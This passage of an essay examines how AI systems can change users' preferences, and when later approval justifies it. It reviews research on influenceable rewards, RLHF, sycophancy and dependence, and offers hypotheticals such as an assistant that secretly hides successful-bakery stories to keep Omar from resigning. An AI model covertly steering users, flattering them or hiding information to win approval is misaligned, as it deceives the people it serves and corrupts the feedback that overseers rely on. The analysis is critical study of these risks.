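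Franklin, Ashton and colleagues gave an early statement of the problem in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). They described a loop in which our preferences affect our actions, which then create new preferences. A recommender system, the software that chooses which songs or videos to show, therefore changes people's tastes even if its designers only wanted clicks. They concluded that trying to make AI satisfy human preferences is futile unless designers recognise that AI can change those preferences.

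They also pointed out two kinds of preference that clicks and star ratings tend to miss. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, as when a man has racist instincts and wishes he didn't. A preference-change preference is about how our preferences form. Someone might be happy to come to love opera through a friend but not through subliminal messages, so he could object to how an AI changed him even if he liked the result.

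### Maya's evenings

Suppose an AI assistant plans Maya's evenings and has two options. Option A is a playlist of pop songs, which is worth +3 by her present standards and would leave those standards unchanged. Option B is a course on string quartets. She finds quartets dull, so she would score the course −1 now, but it would change her taste, and afterwards she would score it +5.

A system that maximises later approval picks the quartets, because 5 is more than 3, while one that judges by Maya's present standards picks the pop songs, because 3 is more than −1. If the course would have started a lifelong love of music, Maya misses something she would have come to value under the second system. Judging by present standards would also forbid a good deal of education, since many pupils see the point of a subject only after they have learned some of it.

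Now suppose that Option B is a gambling app, and keep the numbers the same. Maya thinks slot machines are a waste of an evening, but a few weeks of well-timed small wins would make her love playing them. The system that maximises later approval picks gambling, as it picked quartets, and the one that uses her present standards rejects both. Neither system can determine from the scores alone which change is good for her.

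Maximising later approval also ignores how much Maya objects beforehand. If she scored the gambling app at −1,000 today, the system would still choose it, because only the later +5 counts. This rewards the system for finding whatever change would make her easiest to please.

### Initial, current or final preferences?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough comparison of these options in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They adapted the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step and earns a reward at each step. Normally a fixed rule sets the rewards. In their version, the rewards come from a person whose standards can change in response to what the AI does, so the designers must choose which of the person's standards to use. They compared eight ways of choosing, including using the person's initial, current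 or final preferences.

In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 beforehand and at +100 once he believes the theories.

If only Bob's final preferences count, the AI should convert him, even if it can act just once, because the converted Bob judges everything, including his own conversion. Under this objective, the AI may change a person in any way that leaves them sufficiently pleased at the end. It must avoid a plan that ends in disappointment if another would leave the person more pleased, even if they would enjoy the first plan while it lasted.

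Carroll and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, resembles this objective. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Since people judge an answer after reading it, the model can win these comparisons by flattering them or hiding information, as well as by helping them.

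If Bob's current preferences count, he scores each step by the standards he has at that moment. The first conspiracy theory lowers his total by 100 points and the second raises it by 100, so converting him gives a higher total if there are three or more steps. This objective allows an unwelcome change only if later scores make up for it within the period the designers count. If Maya scores every evening as it happens, and one evening of Option B is enough to change her taste, both options total 9 points after three evenings, but Option B leads by 14 to 12 after four.

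Designers could try to prevent this by making the system plan only a short way ahead. That would protect Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can strengthen the incentive for other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only for the short term will keep using it.

If the AI follows Bob's initial preferences, it never converts him. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will draw him back in if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns its goals from a man, Charlie, while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would then encourage those ways of thinking, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

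Serving people's initial preferences does not always protect them from influence either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. So this objective permits a change that a person will hate, as long as he wanted it beforehand, even though it forbids an education that he doesn't yet want.

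### Requiring every version of the person to agree

Carroll and colleagues also proposed a more cautious objective, which they call ParetoUD. The AI may follow a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one that no other passing plan beats by some standards and at least equals by all the rest. To apply this to Maya, we also need to know what she would think of the pop songs after Option B had changed her taste. Suppose she would still like them a little:

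| | Maya's present standards | Her standards after Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Option A | +3 | +1 |
| Option B | −1 | +5 |

Option A passes, and Option B fails because of the −1 score. This keeps Maya away from the gambling app, but also from the quartets. If the changed Maya would find pop songs unbearable and score them −2, Option A would fail too, and the assistant would have nothing to offer her. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only choice that passes.

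Another objective uses the standards the person would have developed without the AI. This is a little like asking Ruth as she would have been if nobody had treated her. It would allow for changes in Maya's tastes as she got older, but it would still rule out the course if she would never have come across a string quartet by herself.

Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or can be too cautious to be useful. They simplified the problem by assuming that designers already know how a person's standards will change. In practice, an assistant can ask Maya what she wants now, but when it has to choose, it can only predict whether she will approve later. Better forecasting would not remove the difficulty they found, because it remains even when every prediction is correct.

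### A limit on later dissatisfaction

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also judge by final preferences, but they use them to set a limit instead of a goal. The AI tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, and may not follow a plan that leaves the person too dissatisfied afterwards. Their rule uses these symbols:

- τ (tau) is the whole course of the interaction, from the first step to the last. It includes what happens in the world, what the AI does and how it presents its options, and how the person's preferences and beliefs change.
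- θ_T (theta) stands for the person's preferences at T, the final step.
- D_refl(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course, judged by those final preferences. It is high if they would prefer some change to it that was readily available.
- J_refl(τ) is the total that the rule limits. In this version it simply equals D_refl.
- ε_refl (epsilon) is the most dissatisfaction that the rule allows.

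The rule is J_refl(τ) ≤ ε_refl, which means that a person's dissatisfaction must not exceed a set limit. Suppose dissatisfaction is scored from 0 to 10 and the limit is 2. The quartet course is acceptable if Maya finishes it with a score of 1, but not if she finishes with a 6.

A limit is safer than a goal because the AI gains nothing by raising Maya's approval further once it has met the limit. But the limit alone would allow the gambling app if she ended up loving it. It would also allow the pop songs, so it doesn't determine which of the two the AI should choose. If a plan would leave her approval at 4, the AI could meet the limit by improving the plan or by lowering her expectations until she minded less. Lowering her expectations raises the same objection as psychiatric commitment, that treatment can produce the approval used to justify it.

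Kanwal and Tran have other rules that partly deal with this. One limits how far and how fast the AI may move someone's preferences from where they would have gone under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. Under another, the AI should not increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. That would rule out a gambling app that misled Maya about her chances of winning, but not one that told her the odds and hooked her anyway.

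The cap on influence applies equally to a large improvement and a large corruption, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. If a tutor would have given Maya the same love of quartets, the course moves her no further than the baseline and easily passes. That seems sensible, but a casino could propose a human croupier as the baseline for its app. The formula doesn't specify which baselines are suitable, so somebody has to decide that the tutor is and the croupier isn't.

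Kanwal and Tran call their proposal a sketch. They leave much of it open, including how to measure dissatisfaction, how much of it to allow, which parts of the past the person may wish had been different, and what to do if her short-term wants and deeper values conflict at the end.

The choice of T matters too. Maya might love the gambling app after three months and regret it after three years, when her savings are gone. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require approval over a period, but they use a single end point for simplicity.

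Under Kanwal and Tran's rule, Maya's endorsement would be actual if someone asked her at T. But the AI has to choose a plan long before then, so it must rely on a prediction, as Ruth's doctors did in March. Kanwal and Tran report no experiment, so it is unknown how accurate such predictions would be.

### Showing people the consequences first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did run an experiment in *RLHS*, but on a narrower problem. When someone rates a chatbot's advice immediately, the rating depends partly on how they expect things to turn out, and the chatbot can make them too hopeful. Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television, and the chatbot convinces her that a certain model has a 90 per cent chance of being 8K when the real chance is 10 per cent. If a suitable television is worth +1 to her and an unsuitable one −1, she expects the purchase to be worth +0.8, but its real expected value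 is −0.8. Training on her immediate rating rewards the chatbot for misleading her.

In Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, an evaluator rates a chatbot's advice to a shopper only after another model has simulated what she would buy and whether it would meet her needs. The simulated product does not depend on what the chatbot told her, so a false promise doesn't improve the result. They argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate, because the chatbot can't bias it in its own favour.

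They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talked to a chatbot trained either on immediate feedback or on feedback after simulated consequences. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

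| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for an item that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so the best score was 1. The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The differences in the second rating, true utility and regret were much too large to be due to chance.

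This is good evidence that people judge advice better once they know its consequences. But the participants' requirements stayed the same throughout. They changed their ratings because they learned something about the television, much as Ruth changed her mind once she knew the food was safe. The experiment did not test what happens when an AI changes what someone wants, and Liang and colleagues' formula gives each user one fixed set of preferences.

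The method can't settle Maya's case either until someone decides whether her present or future self gives the rating. Suppose the assistant shows her a convincing simulation of herself two years from now, happily listening to quartets. Judging by her present standards, she may still say she doesn't want this life. The simulated Maya would rate it +5, and the simulated gambler would give the same score.

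In the human study, the endorsement came from real people's second ratings, although the purchase they were judging was pretend. In training, the endorsement was only predicted, because a language model simulated both the consequences and the shopper who judged them.

### What a person would endorse on reflection

Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution, which it also uses to train them. The version published in January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), states: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give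 it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

This endorsement is hypothetical, so Claude has to infer it from the conversation. The standard also covers only reliance, one of many kinds of influence. Its advantage over maximising later approval is that Claude cannot meet it just by changing a user's mind. But Askell and colleagues do not say in that passage whether the endorsement should come from the user as they were when they first opened the app or as they are after a year of daily use. By then, the user's idea of a reasonable amount of help may come partly from Claude.

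Reflection is not a neutral test either. Franklin and colleagues point out that defining someone's true preferences as those they would have after calm, informed thought already relies on a meta-preference for calm thought. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments.

The example about wanting to improve one's skills suggests a better way to judge Maya's options, which is to use what she said she wanted before the influence began. Maya finds quartets dull, but she may have told the assistant that she would like to enjoy them. In that case, the −1 is only her opinion of the first few evenings, and the course serves a wish she already has. Few people wish they loved slot machines, so asking about meta-preferences would often distinguish the quartets from the gambling when the scores could not. But this works only for changes that people can already imagine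 wanting. If Maya has never heard a string quartet, she probably has no wish to love them, and the assistant would have to tell her enough about them for her to form that wish.

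## What does the psychiatric record imply for influence by AI?

An AI company that justifies changing its users' desires by predicting that they will later approve has a weaker case than Ruth's doctors had in March. Its methods are usually much gentler, so it has less to justify. But it lacks the doctors' main reason for overruling her, and it has far more opportunity to produce that approval.

| | Ruth's commitment | An AI assistant influencing its users |
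|---|---|---|
| The person's capacity | Her illness may have taken it away | Most users have it |
| Means | Detention and forced medication | Advice, flattery, the choice of what to show |
| Outside review | A judge at a hearing | Usually none for the individual user |
| End point | Discharge | None while the person keeps using it |
| Who collects the verdict | Researchers, sometimes the hospital's own doctors | Usually the company |
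| Reward for a good verdict | Little | The company may train the model on it |
| People affected | One patient at a time | Possibly millions at once |

AI influence is easier to justify because it doesn't involve force. Someone who dislikes an assistant can usually close it, ignore it or ask a friend instead. If an assistant talks Maya into a course on string quartets and she never comes to like them, she has lost a few evenings. When the people who never approve lose so little, a policy can do more good than harm even if fewer than half of users end up approving.

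But people can only resist influence they notice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) discusses covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change them. Ruth knew the hospital was holding her, so she and her lawyer could object. If an assistant quietly leaves options off a list, the user doesn't know there is anything to object to. The paper also quotes a ban on harmful subliminal techniques that the European Parliament proposed in June 2023. The ban exempted approved therapy only if the people exposed to it, or their guardians, had first given specific informed consent.

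Some users would also find it hard to stop using an AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The most dependent users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even asking whether to shower or eat first.

The most important difference that counts against influence by AI is capacity. Ruth's doctors could argue that her refusal came from a delusion. A company can't say that about a user who prefers pop songs to quartets, and under Stone's conditions a competent refusal had to be respected. But Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and argue that safety should come first for those users. That is a good reason for a chatbot to urge someone to call a crisis line, but not to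 reshape everyone else's tastes.

Ruth also went home in June and could think about the hospital from there. Using an AI assistant has no equivalent of discharge, and people may warm to an assistant simply by using it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. How useful and close the chatbot seemed to them depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it knew anything about them. A rating collected during use may therefore partly measure familiarity.

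A single AI model can also make the same mistake with everyone who uses it, whereas a psychiatrist with poor judgement harms their own patients, and a colleague may judge differently. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day.

### Do users approve of what is good for them?

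Approval given straight after a conversation is a poor guide to whether the conversation helped. Much of the evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had told half the chatbots to treat the person's conduct as justified and half to treat it as unjustified.

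People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. According to the 2025 preprint of the same research, they also rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot was a critic rather than a neutral adviser. Nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The other two experiments avoid this second problem by using disputes from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In those experiments, the agreeable answers shifted people's judgement even further. However, everyone gave their ratings immediately, so we don't know what a participant would say after refusing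 to apologise and losing the friend.

Sharma's team found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average, even when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when the transcript showed that users had acted or made a value judgement against their own values.

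A likely explanation is that people can only regret a mistake they have noticed. Most users who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Users who had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the classifiers used expressions of regret to identify such actions. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation separately, so they would have missed regret that came a month later. They also could not know how the same users would have rated a better answer.

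To see whether training on approval would make this worse, Sharma's team tested a preference model, the software that developers use to predict which answers people will like. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the model to select among them. The selected answers were about as deferential as the rest, so the test showed no sign that optimising for predicted approval makes the problem much worse, though it didn't remove the problem either.

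Agreeable chatbots look worse in experiments that last for weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic group found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their contact with real people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

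The difference is small, and people in the sycophantic group spent no less time with others, but its apparent cause matters more than its size. People felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by their friends and family, and this narrow gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop in satisfaction. If that is right, the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged its alternatives. This could produce induced approval without anyone planning it, because a user who now finds talking to her sister an effort will naturally be glad of the assistant.

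Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The best evidence on approval after a delay comes from Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. In the United Kingdom, 2,302 people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95 per cent of the participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later, and three quarters of the advice group said they had followed the advice.

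The researchers then asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, and the two groups' overall ratings and well-being were also about the same. Following any suggestion may cheer people up, or people who follow suggestions may be more cheerful to begin with. Without the hobby group as a control, nobody would have known that advice on serious problems had added nothing measurable, and a company could easily have advertised the one-point gap as proof of good advice.

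AI does sometimes help. In a trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), people offered a well-being app called Flourish reported more positive feelings than a control group after four and six weeks, and their loneliness fell faster. But *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a month with a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with its users had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health, although it lifted their mood for a while. Researchers could tell the helpful product from the merely pleasant one because they measured how people were doing and compared groups, rather than just asking users whether they were satisfied.

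None of these researchers tried to change people's values to make them grateful later. Their results are relevant to whether approval is a trustworthy measure, but don't show whether doing so would work. Cheng, Ibrahim and Luettgau used versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current assistants may have larger or smaller effects.

### The case for judging in hindsight

What people say later should still count for something, because we judge a lot of human influence in hindsight, and often rightly. If a piano teacher makes a bored nine-year-old practise scales, the pupil's opinion at 30 is surely better evidence about the teaching than the pupil's opinion at nine. Kanwal and Tran, who proposed a limit on later dissatisfaction, point to Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desires through habit, and to public health campaigns against smoking. An ex-smoker may be very glad that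 campaigners tried to change her desire to smoke.

If we ignored later approval, we would also have to rely on what people want now, which earlier influence has already shaped. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power affects what people want from work and how far they stand up for themselves. Suppose a woman has learned never to ask for a pay rise. An AI assistant that serves only her present wishes will help her to go on not asking. Her employer, her parents and advertisers have influenced her without running a trial first, so it seems arbitrary to forbid an influence that might do her some good.

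The same goes for persuasion among friends and family. A mother who talks her son out of leaving university may well defend herself by saying he'll thank her one day, and nobody expects her to support that with evidence from a controlled study.

These are good arguments for collecting people's later verdicts and taking them seriously, but weaker ones for influencing someone against their present wishes because we predict they will later approve. The mother knows her son, has to live with his anger if she is wrong, and influences only him. The piano teacher's pupils grow up and leave, so the teacher may never hear what they think at 30, let alone adjust the lessons to make their verdicts more favorable.

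An assistant can also influence people openly. It can tell the woman what her colleagues earn and offer to help her ask for more. If she accepts, she has agreed in advance, so the influence doesn't need her later thanks to justify it. A company needs later approval as a justification mainly when the user would say no if asked now, and that is also when it has the strongest reason to bring about the approval.

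### When would later endorsement be good evidence?

The faults in the psychiatric studies suggest six conditions for using later endorsement as evidence about an AI's influence:

- Someone independent of the company should ask, because doctors interviewed the first Dublin patients, who might have answered out of politeness.
- They should ask after the influence has stopped, because many of the European patients were still in hospital when they first answered.
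- They should ask everyone affected, including people who left, because most of the eligible English patients never gave a verdict.
- They should ask separately about need, approval and gratitude, because the range that people often quote for approval of commitment mixes two different questions.
- They should put the same questions to similar people whom the AI did not influence, because apparently nobody has asked people who narrowly escaped commitment whether they are glad.
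- The company should never train the AI to produce the endorsement, because some insight scales gave patients credit for approving of their hospital stay.

Finding the people who left will probably be as hard for AI researchers as it was for psychiatrists. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers artificial companions, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. Suppose that 70 per cent of the continuing users approved of the effect on their lives, but only 30 per cent of those who had stopped did. Approval would be 70 per cent among current users but 60 per cent among all 439 respondents. Because the other 743 people did not answer, approval among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 22 to 85 per cent.

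The ban on training has to cover indirect methods too. If a company builds ten versions of an assistant and releases whichever one gets the best ratings after six months, it is still selecting for approval, only more slowly. The company can use the survey to find out whether an assistant is harming people, but if it chooses versions by their scores, it needs another measure of whether they do any good.

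### Talking someone out of resigning

Omar, an accountant, tells his AI assistant that he will resign on Friday and open a bakery. The assistant can see his bank balance and predicts that he will be happier in a year if he stays, but it doesn't tell him this. When he looks for advice on opening a bakery, it shows him mostly stories of bakeries that failed. When he asks for a resignation letter, it suggests sleeping on it, and it often mentions how much he likes his colleagues. Omar stays, and when the app asks a year later whether it helped him make the right decision, he taps yes.

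Omar's answer is very weak evidence that the assistant was right. Kanwal and Tran describe research showing that people come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if they were unsure at first. Omar might now be just as glad if he had opened the bakery, and Ruth might have been just as glad if her doctors had left her alone. Omar also doesn't know that the assistant hid examples of bakeries that succeeded, so he is approving of help he thinks was honest.

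A better test would recruit 1,000 users who are planning to resign and who agree to join an experiment in which their assistant may pressure them. Researchers would randomly give half of them an assistant that steers them towards staying, and the other half one that presents the options and their downsides evenly. After six months the company would stop the steering. Six months after that, university researchers would contact all 1,000, including those who had resigned and those who had deleted the app.

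The interviewer would tell each person exactly what their assistant had done, then ask whether they had needed someone to slow them down, whether the assistant had done the right thing, and whether they were grateful. Omar might say yes to the first question and no to the others. His savings would have lasted only four months, but he would have liked the assistant to tell him that openly.

Suppose 70 per cent of the people whom the assistant steered say it acted rightly, and 66 per cent of the other group say the same about theirs. With 500 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce that four-point difference, so the 70 per cent figure would not show that the steering had succeeded. The researchers would also need to know how people's savings, health and working lives had turned out, since people may be content with a bad result if they never see the alternative.

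The company would have to keep these answers out of its training data. Otherwise the next version might learn to make people like Omar feel better about staying, perhaps by sending them news of bakery closures, without getting better at judging who should stay.

Luettgau found that 65 per cent of the people who had talked to the chatbot about their careers later said they had followed its advice. An assistant with a mistaken preference for safe jobs could therefore keep many people in work they should have left.

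If the gap were large, say 80 per cent against 50, the assistant still wouldn't need to steer Omar secretly. It could tell him before Friday that people in his position were much more likely to be satisfied when their assistant had urged them to wait, explain how the researchers know this, and ask whether he would like to wait too. Ruth's doctors could not have relied on explaining the evidence to her in March, because she may have been unable to weigh it. Omar can weigh it, and he may decide to open the bakery anyway.
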